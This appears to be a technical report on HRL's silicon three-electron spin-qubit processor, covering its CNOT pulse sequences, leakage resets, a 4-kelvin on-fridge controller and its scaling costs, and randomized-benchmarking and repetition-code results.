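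The processor described in *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (HRL Quantum Team, 2026) takes 37 pulses over 45 time steps to perform a CNOT. HRL knew of shorter sequences but chose a slower, regular one in which no electron takes part in two consecutive pulses. This gives the disturbance from one pulse time to die away before the next one reaches the same electron. The sequence also partly cancels the effect of magnetic fields that differ between dots.

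*The Power of Power-of-SWAP* (2026) proves that half-swap pulses alone are enough for any computation on three-electron qubits. HRL uses half-swaps and full swaps for much of its CNOT but adds pulses with other areas, presumably to keep the sequence shorter.

### Leakage and how HRL resets it

A qubit has leaked when its three electrons have a total spin of 3/2. Pulses between the electrons of one qubit cannot cause this, even if their areas are wrong, because they preserve the qubit's total spin. Leakage comes from inaccurate pulses between qubits and from magnetic fields that differ from dot to dot. Minato simulated a CNOT with every pulse 1% too long and found an error of 0.53%, about a third of which was leakage. The same mistake in a Hadamard gave an error of about 0.01%, with no leakage.

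Leakage is worse than an ordinary error of the same size because it persists. A leaked superconducting qubit tends to fall back into its valid states by losing energy. In HRL's qubit, the leaked states have almost the same energy as the valid ones, so nothing brings the electrons back. A leaked qubit always reads as 1, and gates between it and its neighbours go wrong and may make the neighbours leak too.

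Ordinary error correction handles this poorly. Minato simulated one round of a repetition code, again with a 1% error in every pulse, and made no allowance for leakage. In three of the four versions of the circuit, the corrected result was wrong 38 to 93 times as often as the uncorrected data.

HRL handles leakage with a procedure from *A reset-if-leaked procedure for encoded spin qubits* (Langrock and DiVincenzo, 2020). A leaked qubit must lose one unit of total spin, going from 3/2 to 1/2, to return to the code. Exchange cannot destroy that unit but can move it to other electrons. A pair of extra electrons can absorb it by changing from a singlet to a triplet, but a single electron cannot because its spin is always 1/2.

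The procedure therefore starts by preparing two spare electrons next to the qubit as a singlet. A fixed sequence of pulses then acts on all five electrons. If the qubit has not leaked, the sequence leaves its information unchanged. If it has, the sequence transfers one unit of spin to the spare pair and returns the qubit to the code. Because the same pulses work in both cases, there is no need to detect first whether the qubit has leaked.

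The reset returns the qubit to a valid state but does not recover the lost information, so the state is probably wrong. This is an ordinary error that a code can find and correct. Langrock and DiVincenzo's shortest sequence takes 14 pulses. A 19-pulse version also leaves the spare pair as a triplet whenever the qubit had leaked, so measuring the pair shows whether the qubit leaked. HRL's 2026 processor uses versions with 21 or 24 pulses, and in tests they kept leakage from building up.

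These extra pulses cause some errors themselves, so resetting a qubit is worthwhile only if more leakage has built up than the reset is likely to add. Another option is a two-qubit gate that prevents leakage from spreading. *Simulating the Open System Dynamics of Multiple Exchange-Only Qubits* (2026) compares an ordinary 28-pulse CNOT with a 47-pulse leakage-controlled one. The longer gate keeps a leaked qubit from affecting its partner but gives noise more time to act, and neither gate is better in every circuit. HRL's 2026 CNOT stops the spread in only one direction, and HRL relies on frequent resets for the rest.

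### The idea's origins at IBM, Basel and Berkeley

In 1998, Daniel Loss at the University of Basel and David DiVincenzo at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, proposed the single-electron version of the spin qubit in *Quantum Computation with Quantum Dots*. They planned to use exchange between dots for two-qubit gates and local magnetic fields, perhaps from a scanning-probe tip or a magnetic dot, to rotate single spins. A gate equivalent to a CNOT would take two half-swaps and three single-spin rotations. NCCR SPIN's *Quantum silicon is making waves* (2026) credits this proposal with founding spin-qubit research. NCCR SPIN, a Swiss research programme, has an interest in the claim, since Loss is its co-director and DiVincenzo sits on its advisory board.

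The three-electron version followed two years later, when DiVincenzo, Bacon and colleagues (2000) published *Universal Quantum Computation with the Exchange Interaction*. DiVincenzo was the only author at IBM. Guido Burkard was at Basel, and Dave Bacon, Julia Kempe and Birgitta Whaley were at the University of California, Berkeley.

Mathematicians and physicists already knew that exchange was enough in principle, but not how many pulses a useful gate would take. DiVincenzo and colleagues searched numerically and found that any single-qubit gate needed at most four pulses. A CNOT needed 19, plus some single-qubit gates before and after. They estimated that using exchange alone would take three times as many devices and about ten times as many clock cycles, but would remove the need to control magnetic fields at each spin.

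Their CNOT worked only if the third electron in each qubit pointed up, which required a magnetic field. They also searched sequences of up to 36 pulses for one that would work without the field, but found none. Another group later found one with about 50 pulses. In 2011 Bryan Fong of HRL and Stephen Wandzura, who worked at a small company nearby, cut the number to 22.

Fong and Wandzura used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. Their program started with a population of pulse sequences, made random changes, joined the start of one sequence to the end of another, and kept the sequences that were short and close to a CNOT. It found the 22-pulse sequence after a few weeks on an Apple server, and the researchers wrote down its pulse areas exactly. They also found the first explicit sequence for removing leakage, which took 30 pulses and a whole spare qubit.

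Buying HRL therefore gives IBM a working version of an idea that one of its own researchers helped invent. But much of the work needed to make the idea practical happened outside IBM. HRL developed the devices and many of the pulse sequences, and DiVincenzo had moved to Germany by the time he worked on the 2020 reset procedure.

### HRL's experiments from 2018 to 2023

Andrews and colleagues tested a single three-electron qubit with randomized benchmarking, a standard way of measuring gate errors. They applied a random series of gates, followed by one more that should return the qubit to 0, and repeated this with series of up to 2,000 gates. The chance of reading 0 falls as the series gets longer, and a faster fall means a larger average gate error.

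An ordinary two-state qubit should read 0 half the time once errors have scrambled it completely. For HRL's qubit, the share of 0 readings fell to 25%, as expected if the electrons had spread evenly over all eight spin states, since only two of them read as 0.

To measure leakage separately, the researchers changed the last gate so that half the runs should have ended in 1 and the other half in 0. Ordinary errors affect both kinds of run equally, but a leaked qubit always reads as 1, so leakage makes the two sets of results differ. The average gate error was 0.35%, of which 0.17% was leakage.

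They then deliberately made each pulse too strong or too weak by up to 6%. The total error rose to 2.0%, but leakage stayed at about 0.15%. This is good evidence for the theory's prediction that inaccurate pulses within a qubit do not cause leakage. Most of the leakage came from atomic nuclei in the chip, some of which act as tiny magnets and produce a slightly different field at each dot.

A complete set of gates also needed a reliable six-dot chip, which took HRL several more years. Weinstein and colleagues built one, released their results in 2022 and published them in *Nature* in 2023. They demonstrated single-qubit gates, a CNOT and a swap of two whole qubits, which together are more than enough for any computation, as well as a two-qubit gate designed to limit the spread of leakage.

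| Two-qubit operation | Pulses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two qubits | 15 | 0.7% |
| CNOT | 28 | 3.7% |
| Leakage-controlled gate | 45 | 6.2% |

The CNOT took more than Fong and Wandzura's 22 pulses at least partly because of the layout. Their sequence is for a row in which the pairs that define 0 and 1 sit next to each other in the middle, but HRL put those pairs at the outer ends, close to the sensors.

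The CNOT's 3.7% error was far too high for error correction. Most of it came from magnetic noise, and less than 6% of it came from electrical noise. An idle pair of spins lost its phase in about 3.5 microseconds. With 10-nanosecond pulses and 20-nanosecond gaps, the CNOT lasted 0.84 microseconds. Leaving the spins idle for that long would have caused an error of about (0.84/3.5)², or 5.8%. The CNOT's error was lower because the operation moves spin states between dots, which averages out some of the differences in magnetic field.

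HRL could therefore improve the gates by pulsing faster or by removing more of the magnetic nuclei. The silicon layer in the 2022 device was purified, with only 800 magnetic silicon atoms per million, but the silicon-germanium around it was not. For the 2026 processor, HRL purified both, and the spins kept their phase for about 20 microseconds.

### How accurate each pulse has to be

The 2026 processor still has the full overhead of the three-electron design, with three dots per qubit, four pulses per single-qubit gate and 37 per CNOT. Dividing its average gate errors by the number of pulses per gate gives a rough estimate of the error per pulse.

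| Gate | Pulses | Average error | Error per pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNOT, 2022 device | 28 | 3.7% | 0.13% |
| CNOT, 2026 processor | 37 | 0.3% | 0.008% |
| Single-qubit gate, 2026 processor | 4 | 0.02% | 0.005% |

The 2026 CNOT has about one-twelfth the error of the earlier one and uses nine more pulses, so the error per pulse fell by a factor of about 16. That error rate is now roughly one failure in 12,000 pulses for a CNOT and one in 20,000 for a single-qubit gate.

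A gate's error grows with the square of the error in pulse area, so the area does not have to be accurate to one part in 12,000. In the 2018 experiment, changing the area of every pulse by a fraction Δ added about 4.4Δ² to the error of an average gate, or 1.6Δ² per pulse. By that formula, an error of 0.005% to 0.008% per pulse corresponds to an area error of 0.6% to 0.7%. Minato's simulations give a similar figure for the CNOT, about 0.75%.

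For a pulse of 1 nanosecond, 0.7% is 7 picoseconds. The voltage must also be accurate. If J changes with voltage as steeply as it did in the 2018 device, an error of about a tenth of a millivolt would change the area by 0.6%. These figures would hold if pulse errors were the only source of gate error, but magnetic fields also contribute, so the real pulses must be somewhat more accurate.

Constant mistakes also do more harm than random ones over a long computation, because they build up while random mistakes partly cancel. When Minato lengthened a simulated chain of CNOTs from 48 to 968 pulses, the total error grew 23-fold with random mistakes and 512-fold with constant ones. After about a thousand pulses, a constant mistake of 0.1% did 46 times as much damage as random mistakes of the same size.

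## Controlling the qubits from inside the refrigerator

HRL's processor gets its control pulses from a custom chip inside the refrigerator, a few centimetres from the qubits, while most quantum computers get theirs from outside. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for superconducting machines, in which room-temperature racks of signal generators, microwave sources, amplifiers and digitisers connect to the refrigerator through coaxial cables. This is flexible and works well for small processors. But each qubit typically needs several connections, so the number of cables grows roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, and the racks become too bulky and expensive at thousands of channels.

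### The wiring problem

HRL uses a dilution refrigerator, which cools in stages. *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* (Shresthamali, Byun et al., 2026) describes a typical one with stages at about 50, 4, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 kelvin and the qubits at the coldest stage. Colder stages can remove much less heat. HRL's refrigerator can remove several watts at 4 kelvin but only a thousandth of a watt at 0.1 kelvin.

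Cables and the parts attached to them add heat in three ways. Metal conducts heat down from the warmer stages, amplifiers and signal-reducing components give off heat, and current warms any wire that has resistance. Conduction alone can limit the number of qubits. *Ingress Cryogenic Receivers Toward Scalable Quantum Information Processing* (2025) estimates that a machine with one stainless-steel coaxial cable per qubit and about 1.5 watts of cooling at 4 kelvin could control at most about 1,500 qubits, which works out to a milliwatt of cooling per cable.

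Better cables reduce the heating problem but don't solve it. When Shresthamali and colleagues modelled a superconducting machine with modern low-heat cables and a larger refrigerator, the limit moved from the coldest stages to the 4 kelvin stage, where the readout amplifiers and their supply wires became the main source of heat. Optical fibres conduct much less heat than metal, but they need light detectors in the cold, which also give off heat.

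The electronics outside the refrigerator also use a lot of power. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (Santos, Nath and colleagues, 2026) estimates the power needed by a machine with one electron and three control electrodes per qubit. If every electrode had its own room-temperature output, the instruments alone would need about 15 megawatts for a million qubits.

### Three places for the controller

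The controller can stay at room temperature, sit beside the qubits, or go somewhere in between. The choice is a trade between wiring and cooling. Physics sets a minimum for the work a refrigerator must do to remove heat:

work per watt of heat = (room temperature − cold temperature) / cold temperature

In a room at 300 kelvin, removing one watt of heat takes at least 74 watts of power at 4 kelvin and about 3,000 watts at 0.1 kelvin. Real refrigerators need far more. Santos and colleagues assume one draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, which provides only a few watts of cooling at 4 kelvin.

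| Controller's location | Wiring | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | Several precise analogue cables per qubit, through every stage | None for the controller, but every cable brings in heat |
| 4 kelvin | Digital and power lines from outside, then short signal lines to the qubits | A few watts for the whole controller |
| Beside the qubits | Very short signal lines | About a milliwatt or less for the whole controller |

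A controller beside the qubits would have the simplest wiring. The University of Sydney (2025) reported that its researchers had built one, a silicon chip that controls spin qubits at a few thousandths of a kelvin above absolute zero. But *Optimising Cryogenic Wiring for Microwave-frequency Millikelvin Quantum Processors* (2026) notes that the very low cooling power at such temperatures strongly limits this approach, and that most cold control chips have worked only at 4 kelvin.

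HRL chose to run the controller at 4 kelvin, which moves the difficult wiring to the short stretch between the controller and the qubits. That wiring has to carry hundreds of signals but almost no heat.

### From program to pulse

The controller is a silicon chip measuring 21 by 19 millimetres, with about 70 million transistors and 156 output channels. A commercial foundry made it with a 130-nanometre process, which is old by the standards of computer processors. According to *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit*, 150 of the outputs each drive one electrode on the qubit chip. Of the other six, HRL uses three for diagnostics and leaves three unconnected.

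At room temperature, HRL's compiler turns each gate into a list of exchange pulses and the list into machine code, which digital lines carry to the controller. The controller's instruction memory holds 6,144 words of 32 bits, or about 24 kilobytes. That is enough even for an error-correction test that takes more than 300,000 pulses in a single run, because loops and jumps let a short program repeat the same steps many times.

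Six sequencers read the instructions at up to 250 million steps per second. On each step, a sequencer sends an address, rather than a voltage or waveform, to the small memory attached to each output. Each memory holds up to 512 24-bit commands, and the command at that address determines what the output does, such as produce a pulse of a certain length. HRL can assign any output to any sequencer, which helps it work around faulty parts of a qubit chip.

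The next step uses the controller's 366 digital-to-analogue converters, circuits that turn a number into a voltage. Each can produce 0 to 1 volt in steps of less than 10 microvolts. An exchange pulse normally takes about 35 nanoseconds, and the converters cannot change their output fast enough to make one. HRL changes their output to load electrons into the dots and to prepare and measure qubits.

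For an exchange pulse, one converter holds the resting voltage and another holds the pulse voltage. A fast switch moves the output from the resting voltage to the pulse voltage and back, and one of 78 pulse generators sets how long the pulse lasts. Its length can be set from 0.4 to 6 nanoseconds in steps of about a picosecond, and the voltage rises in about 150 picoseconds. The same timing signal drives the electrodes over the two dots on either side of the barrier, so all three voltages change together. Each generator can fire about once every 24 nanoseconds.

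HRL's gates can tolerate errors of about 7 picoseconds or a tenth of a millivolt, and the controller's time and voltage steps are several times smaller than these. Random variation in pulse length is less than 0.1%, which is also well within the limit.

The pulse then enters a ribbon cable of niobium and polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. The ribbon is 6 centimetres long and about 1 centimetre wide. It has 296 signal wires, each about 2 micrometres across and surrounded by its own metal shield. The ribbon carries the 150 changing signals and 35 constant voltages. Less than one ten-thousandth of a signal's voltage leaks from one wire to the next.

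Niobium makes this possible because it superconducts below about 8.5 kelvin in this ribbon. In an ordinary metal, the same electrons carry both current and heat, so good electrical conductors usually conduct heat well too. In a superconductor, the electrons that carry current without resistance carry no heat. The wires can also be extremely thin without weakening the signal. As a result, the whole ribbon conducts only about 10 microwatts of heat from the controller to the coldest stage.

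At the far end, the pulse reaches the electrodes over the dots and switches on the exchange interaction. The electrodes draw almost no current, so the pulse reflects back up the ribbon. The round trip takes about 3 nanoseconds. The controller's output absorbs most of the reflection, but the rest could distort the next pulse, which is one reason HRL's CNOT sequence is so long.

### Why voltage pulses suit a small chip

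Only the area of an exchange pulse matters, so switching between two steady voltages can produce the pulse. Digital chips do almost the same thing when they change a 0 to a 1.

The microwave pulses for a superconducting qubit, usually at around 5 gigahertz, must rise and fall smoothly, because an abrupt edge contains other frequencies that can cause leakage. A cold controller for these qubits therefore has to generate a shaped waveform and shift it up to the right frequency, as *A Cryogenic Hybrid Photonic/CMOS Controller Architecture for Scalable Superconducting Qubit Control* (2026) explains. At a billion samples per second, a 20-nanosecond waveform takes 20 values on each channel. HRL's controller needs one command per pulse, and its converters can hold their outputs constant while the switch forms the pulse.

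In *HRL demonstrates a silicon quantum processing unit that runs error correction*, an article on HRL Laboratories' website, David DiVincenzo compares this approach to reduced instruction set computing, in which processors use simpler basic operations but need more of them for each task. HRL's approach has a similar tradeoff, since its simple controller requires extra electrons and long pulse sequences.

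The controller must also produce little electrical noise, because spin qubits are very sensitive to it. Matthew Reed, who led the work at HRL, said conventional wisdom was against placing a chip that switches an amp of current a few inches from them. HRL measured less than 10 microvolts of low-frequency noise at the qubit chip's electrodes, which is good evidence that the controller can sit this close. The measurement does not cover the faster disturbances that one pulse can cause in the next. Imperfect pulses still cause much of the processor's remaining error.

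### Power for a million qubits

HRL estimates that the controller uses at most 3.5 watts with all six sequencers running random test programs at once. In a test with one sequencer, HRL measured 2.8 watts.

| Part of the controller | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| Digital circuits | 0.79 |
| Voltage converters | 0.76 |
| Pulse generators | 0.58 |
| Amplifiers that steady the voltages | 0.52 |
| Switches | 0.18 |

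The 4 kelvin stage can handle this. HRL estimates that about 6 watts of cooling are available for the controller, and that the cables from room temperature add less than 0.2 watts of heat. HRL got the 6-watt figure by heating the stage while checking whether the ribbon still had zero resistance, because too much heat at the ribbon's upper end would stop it superconducting.

The processor has room for up to 18 qubits, so 3.5 watts is about 0.19 watts per qubit. Shresthamali and colleagues expect useful fault-tolerant superconducting computers to need millions of physical qubits, and a large spin-qubit machine could need a similar number. At that rate, a million qubits would produce about 190 kilowatts of heat at 4 kelvin, more than 30,000 times what HRL's refrigerator can remove from its controller. That refrigerator could support about 30 qubits with today's controller.

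Even an ideal refrigerator would need about 14 megawatts to remove 190 kilowatts of heat at 4 kelvin. Santos and colleagues estimate about the same power for room-temperature instruments, although for a different kind of spin qubit. HRL's approach therefore solves much of the wiring problem, but at its present power per qubit it would not save electricity in a large machine.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because nobody would build a million-qubit controller by copying this one 56,000 times. The analogue circuits use 72% of the measured power, and most of that is constant because the outputs usually pulse less than 10% of the time. HRL can already switch off unused parts of the chip. A newer manufacturing process should reduce the power the digital circuits use, and one sequencer could direct more outputs. HRL gave no target for power per qubit, but wrote that it had found ways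 to cut it substantially and did not need them for this processor.

Another option is to share each signal source between many electrodes. Santos and colleagues modelled a cold switch that connects one source to up to 500 electrodes in turn, with a small capacitor holding each electrode's voltage until its next turn. They estimated that the entire million-qubit machine would then use about 100 kilowatts. Their shortest pulses last 500 nanoseconds, so a switch that changes a billion times per second can change 500 times during one pulse. HRL's pulses last only a few nanoseconds and can repeat every 24 nanoseconds, so the same switch would have time for far fewer electrodes. Sharing should work better for the steady voltages that HRL's converters hold between pulses.

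The total could be higher, because the 3.5 watts excludes the electronics that digitise the qubits' measurements, and a large machine may need those inside the refrigerator too. The controller also needs power from outside. *Power Delivery for Cryogenic Scalable Quantum Applications* (2025) points out that supply wires conduct heat, waste some of the power they carry and let in noise, and that these problems become harder to manage as a machine grows.

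HRL Laboratories' *HRL demonstrates a silicon quantum processor that runs itself* (2026), the press release for the *Nature* paper, says the company aims to fit each computer into a single refrigerator. With 6 watts available, a million-qubit controller would have to use about 6 microwatts per qubit. A larger refrigerator would raise this limit, and IBM (2026) announced in August that it had joined two cryogenic modules into one cold space, in a design meant to hold hundreds of linked quantum chips. But a larger refrigerator is unlikely to make up a factor of 30,000, so most of the improvement has to come from the controller.

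### Wires for a million qubits

The wiring between the controller and the qubits has a similar problem. HRL uses 150 changing signals for 18 qubits, or 8.3 per qubit, so a million qubits would need 8.3 million. Those signals would fill about 28,000 of HRL's ribbons, which would be 280 metres wide if laid side by side. Each ribbon carries 10 microwatts of heat, so together they would bring 0.28 watts to the coldest stage, where HRL's refrigerator can remove a milliwatt at 0.1 kelvin. That is enough cooling for the wiring of about 3,500 qubits, so the controller's power is the tighter limit today.

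This calculation is also rough. HRL has made ribbons with up to 500 wires, and switches on or next to the qubit chip could let one wire serve many electrodes, although they would add heat where it does the most harm. HRL's researchers say they still need a cable that is easier to manufacture and a better way to route wires within the qubit chip, among other advances. HRL's Thaddeus Ladd argued in a 2026 conference talk, *The Path to the Silicon Qubit Microchip*, that chips with millions of these qubits are achievable, but the talk's published summary has no wiring or power budget for such a chip.

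The connection to room temperature should be easier to scale, because the controller's 66 digital connections carry programs and settings rather than individual pulses. Doubling the number of qubits would not necessarily double the number of connections.

### Does the processor run itself?

In its press release, HRL describes "a quantum processor that runs itself" and says the controller ran error correction without "real-time input from room-temperature electronics". The second claim is accurate because, once HRL loads a program, the controller generates every changing signal and needs only power, a clock and steady voltages from outside. HRL ran hundreds of rounds of syndrome extraction this way, showing that the controller can run more than isolated gates.

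The phrase "runs itself" is an overstatement, because HRL reads out the qubits partly with electronics outside the refrigerator. To measure a qubit, HRL applies a voltage to a sensor near the dots and detects the resulting current. An amplifier at 4 kelvin strengthens the signal, and ordinary electronics at room temperature turn it into digital data. PostQuantum, a commentary site, noted that news coverage of the processor had left this out. The title of HRL's longer article refers to "all its control electronics housed inside the cryostat", which is true only if control excludes readout and the sources of the steady voltages.

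The missing step matters because error correction normally involves acting on the measurements. In HRL's tests, the controller followed a fixed program and the researchers interpreted the results afterwards. They could do this because the leakage reset works without a measurement and the tests only had to preserve information. A fault-tolerant computer has to interpret its syndromes while it runs, since the correct next gate sometimes depends on them. HRL's controller has inputs that let an outside signal make a program branch, so the designers have prepared for this, but the published tests ran without one.

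HRL expects to move the digitisers into the refrigerator in future systems. Its paper cites another group's cold digitiser, which uses 0.5 milliwatts per qubit. At that rate, digitisers for 18 qubits would use 9 milliwatts, which adds little to the controller's 3.5 watts, but digitisers for a million qubits would use 500 watts. The circuits that interpret the data would also need power.

People and outside computers still set up the processor. HRL's researchers find the right voltages for each chip using both manual and automatic methods, and they want more uniform chips to reduce this work. Once somebody has tuned the processor, it can run a stored program on its own.

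### Operating temperature

HRL's processor runs much colder than the 1 kelvin that IBM gives for spin qubits. The refrigerator's coldest stage can stay below 0.02 kelvin with the whole system installed, and the electrons in the dots averaged 0.15 kelvin. Electrons are often warmer than the refrigerator because electrical noise heats them and they lose heat slowly. HRL worked out their temperature from how abruptly an electron enters a dot as the voltage changes, because heat makes that transition more gradual. The electrons were colder than in HRL's earlier system with room-temperature control, so the controller does not seem to warm the qubits much.

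According to HRL's paper, preparing and measuring its qubits accurately requires ultra-low temperatures. Both steps depend on the energy difference between singlets and triplets, which heat makes harder to detect. The typical thermal energy at 1 kelvin is nearly seven times what it is at 0.15 kelvin.

IBM's claim is still true of some spin qubits. Intel and QuTech, a research institute in the Netherlands, controlled two of them above 1 kelvin, with a single-qubit gate error as low as 0.7%. HRL's colder qubits average 0.02%, but the Intel and QuTech device was older and designed differently, so temperature may account for only part of the gap. Santos and colleagues say researchers are still studying how working near 1 kelvin affects gate accuracy. HRL has not published a test of this processor at that temperature.

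If HRL's qubits could work at 1 kelvin, a refrigerator could remove much more heat. Santos and colleagues put the cooling power of a commercial refrigerator at that temperature at about 0.7 watts, 700 times what HRL's refrigerator provides at 0.1 kelvin. That would be enough to absorb the 0.28 watts from the ribbons of a million-qubit machine, but not the 190 kilowatts from the controller.

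## What HRL's processor achieved in tests

HRL published its test results in *Nature* on 29 July 2026, six days after IBM signed the agreement to buy the company. It had released a preprint in April. The qubit chip has 54 quantum dots in three rows, enough for 18 qubits in a three-by-six grid. IBM Research gives 56 dots in its history of HRL, probably by mistake, because IBM gives 54 in its explainer and 18 three-dot qubits need exactly 54. HRL's largest experiment used seven qubits.

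HRL's results come from more than one copy of the hardware. HRL measured its lowest gate errors and ran an error-detecting code on a later copy, which had a newer controller, a better circuit board under the qubit chip and improved readout amplifiers. It ran the repetition codes, which produced the most widely reported result, on earlier hardware with less accurate gates.

### How HRL measured gate errors

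A good gate fails so rarely that errors in preparing and reading the qubit would hide its failures. HRL therefore used randomized benchmarking, which lets gate errors build up over long series of gates. HRL used this method in its 2018 experiment and has since extended it to two qubits.

The controller now picks the n gates of each series with a random-number generator on the chip. The generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so HRL can still work out in advance the last gate, which should bring the qubits to a known result. The gates have to be random because repeating a single gate many times might cancel its errors or compound them. A random series averages the errors into a steady decay. Errors in preparation and measurement lower the whole decay curve but don't change how fast it falls.

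In some two-qubit runs both qubits should end as 0, and in the others at least one should end as 1. HRL records how often both read 0 in each kind of run. The difference between the two, D, starts near 1 and shrinks as the series gets longer:

D = D₀(1 − p)ⁿ

Leakage also lowers a weighted average of the two kinds of run, while ordinary errors leave that average unchanged, so HRL can calculate the leakage per gate, Γ, separately. The average error of a two-qubit gate is then

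error = ¾p + ¼Γ

The ¾ is there because two completely scrambled qubits still end in the right state a quarter of the time. Without leakage, a p of 0.4% would mean a gate error of 0.3%, and D would halve after about 170 gates.

This gives the average error for all two-qubit gates. To isolate the CNOT's error, HRL repeats the experiment with a CNOT after every random gate and subtracts the first error from the second. If the random gates alone had an error of 0.5% and the combination had 0.8%, for example, the CNOT's error would be about 0.3%.

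These measurements gave HRL's average errors of 0.02% for single-qubit gates and about 0.3% for the CNOT. PostQuantum's *HRL Built a Silicon Quantum Processor That Controls Itself Inside the Cryostat* (2026) gives the CNOT average as 0.35% in the *Nature* version, while the April preprint and HRL's own article about the published paper both give 0.3%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

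The lowest CNOT error that HRL could reproduce was 0.09%, but results this low are hard to trust. The subtraction assumes that the CNOT's errors are unrelated to those of the random gates. In HRL's lowest-error dataset, the CNOT's leakage came out larger than its total error, which is impossible. HRL thinks the added CNOTs made the sequence more regular, so the pulses disturbed each other less and the random gates improved. The average error is therefore a better guide to the processor's performance than the lowest one.

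The CNOT was also slightly less accurate when HRL sent protective pulses to all the other qubits at the same time, as a real computation would require. HRL attributes the difference to a slower pulse rate.

### Noise in the qubit chip

HRL measured another chip of the same type in a separate test system, with room-temperature electronics, to find out how much of the gate error came from the qubit chip and how much from everything connected to it. When HRL left the exchange interaction on, the two spins swapped back and forth a median of 674 times before electrical noise in the chip reduced the swing to 37% of its original size.

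In HRL's simulations, electrical and magnetic noise from the chip together cause an error of only 0.02% per CNOT, about one-fifteenth of the measured average. The rest must come from other sources, and *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* names two: pulses whose area is slightly wrong and steady differences in magnetic field between the dots.

HRL also reports progress on a problem specific to silicon. An electron in a silicon dot has two low-energy states called valleys, and the energy gap between them normally varies at random from dot to dot. If the gap is very small, the electron can end up in the wrong valley and spoil the qubit. The gap is usually between tens and a few hundred millionths of an electronvolt. HRL changed the layers of silicon and germanium to widen it, and two example measurements gave 1,040 and 1,810 millionths. The typical thermal energy of HRL's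 electrons, at 0.15 kelvin, is about 13 millionths. HRL saw no sign that small valley gaps had affected any of its devices. Avoiding small gaps matters more for large chips than for the seven-qubit tests, because the chance of at least one bad dot rises with the number of dots.

### The distance-5 repetition code

A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information undetected. A repetition code with five data qubits has distance 5 and can correct any two flips. It requires four checks, one for each pair of neighbouring qubits. HRL did these in two waves per round, using the same two spare qubits each time.

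HRL stored an ordinary 0 or 1 in the five data qubits rather than a superposition. It then ran between 1 and 200 rounds of checks, measured the data qubits and worked out whether the stored bit had survived. It repeated the experiment 50,000 times for each number of rounds. A single run of 200 rounds took 1,805 preparations, 805 measurements and 335,422 exchange pulses.

That is about 1,680 pulses per round. The eight CNOTs account for only about 300 of them, and the leakage resets for about 110 more. Most of the rest move qubits or protect idle ones. HRL can prepare and measure qubits only at certain places near the sensors, so it has to swap most of the data qubits in and out. A flaw in a circuit board also prevented it from coupling two of the data qubits directly. HRL protects each idle qubit with a series of swaps among its three electrons, so that each spin state spends equal time in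 each dot and the differences in magnetic field between the dots average out.

The stored bit flipped with a probability of 0.50% per round. HRL also analysed smaller groups of three data qubits from the same runs, which amount to distance-3 codes, and found an average of 2.3%. It calculated the improvement as a factor of 4.7. If ε is the error per round, the chance of a wrong result after n rounds is

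[1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ] / 2

which gives the following.

| Rounds | Wrong at distance 3 | Wrong at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 45% | 20% |
| 200 | 50% | 43% |

After 200 rounds, the stored bit was close to random even in the larger code. HRL ran the processor that long to measure the error per round and to see whether performance got worse over time.

The rounds are also slow. HRL reports that 164 rounds take 14 milliseconds, or about 85 microseconds each, although a CNOT takes only about 0.9 microseconds. HRL argues that silicon qubits are fast enough to finish computations of trillions of operations in a useful time. At this speed, a trillion operations run one after another would take 2.7 years if each took a single round. Some operations can run in parallel, but many logical operations take several rounds. HRL will probably need much shorter rounds,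 though it was not trying to minimise their length in this experiment.

### What a 4.7-fold gain would mean at larger distances

Thaddeus Ladd, who led the theory work at HRL, said "the real test of error correction" is whether errors fall as the code grows. If every increase of two in the distance kept dividing the error by 4.7, the repetition code would improve as follows.

| Distance | Error per round | About one in |
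|---|---|---|
| 3 (measured) | 2.3% | 43 |
| 5 (measured) | 0.50% | 200 |
| 7 | 0.11% | 940 |
| 11 | 0.005% | 21,000 |
| 15 | 0.0002% | 460,000 |
| 25 | 0.0000001% | 1 billion |

HRL has measured only the first two rows, and measurements at two distances can't show that the gain stays constant. Codes improve this quickly only if errors affect qubits independently. A rare event that disturbs many qubits at once could have no visible effect at distance 5 but still limit the code's performance at distance 15.

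The added qubits must also be as good as the first ones. HRL separately ran a distance-3 code on four qubits chosen for their performance, and the error was 0.32% per round. That is lower than the distance-5 code's 0.50% and one-seventh of the distance-3 average from the same runs as the distance-5 code. Better qubits probably explain much of this, but other conditions differed too. HRL decoded the results of the four-qubit test with a standard program that looks for the most likely set of errors, and the distance-5 results with a much simpler method. The stray magnetic field was 18 microteslas in the four-qubit test and 160 microteslas, about three times the Earth's field, in the distance-5 test.

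The more basic limitation is that a repetition code corrects only one of the two types of quantum error. HRL's result is somewhat more informative than the same result would be for many other qubits, because the three-electron design makes bit flips and phase errors similar. A code that handles one type well should handle the other about equally well. But a full code has to handle both at once with the same data qubits, which takes more gates. In the surface code, most checks involve four data qubits instead of two. Even the smallest useful version takes 24 CNOTs per round, compared with eight in HRL's distance-5 repetition code. The extra gates can cause more errors, and they make qubits wait longer.

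The surface code's rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the difference. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error of 0.3%, each step in distance would reduce the logical error by a factor of about 3.3. Reaching one error in a billion rounds would take a distance of 31, or about 1,900 physical qubits per logical qubit. This estimate assumes that every operation, including measurement and waiting, has an error of 0.3%, so the true requirement could be quite different.

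HRL's chip has 18 qubits and the smallest standard surface code needs only 17, but running that code on the chip's three-by-six grid would take extra swaps. PostQuantum points out that Google has already shown errors falling across several code distances in a surface code, a harder test that HRL has not attempted. In another article, PostQuantum concludes that HRL's repetition code has moved silicon only partway to break-even, where a logical qubit lasts longer than the physical qubits in it.

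### Turning the leakage resets off

HRL tested its leakage resets by running the selected distance-3 code with and without them. It counted detection events, which occur when a check gives a different result from the round before. The share of checks that changed stayed steady from round to round with the resets but kept rising without them, as expected if leaked qubits were building up and disturbing their neighbours.

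This result is strong evidence that the resets work, because HRL changed only one part of the circuit and the effect matched the theory. It shows that, at least on these qubits, a reset removes more leakage than its own pulses create. HRL thinks effective error correction probably requires steady detection rates.

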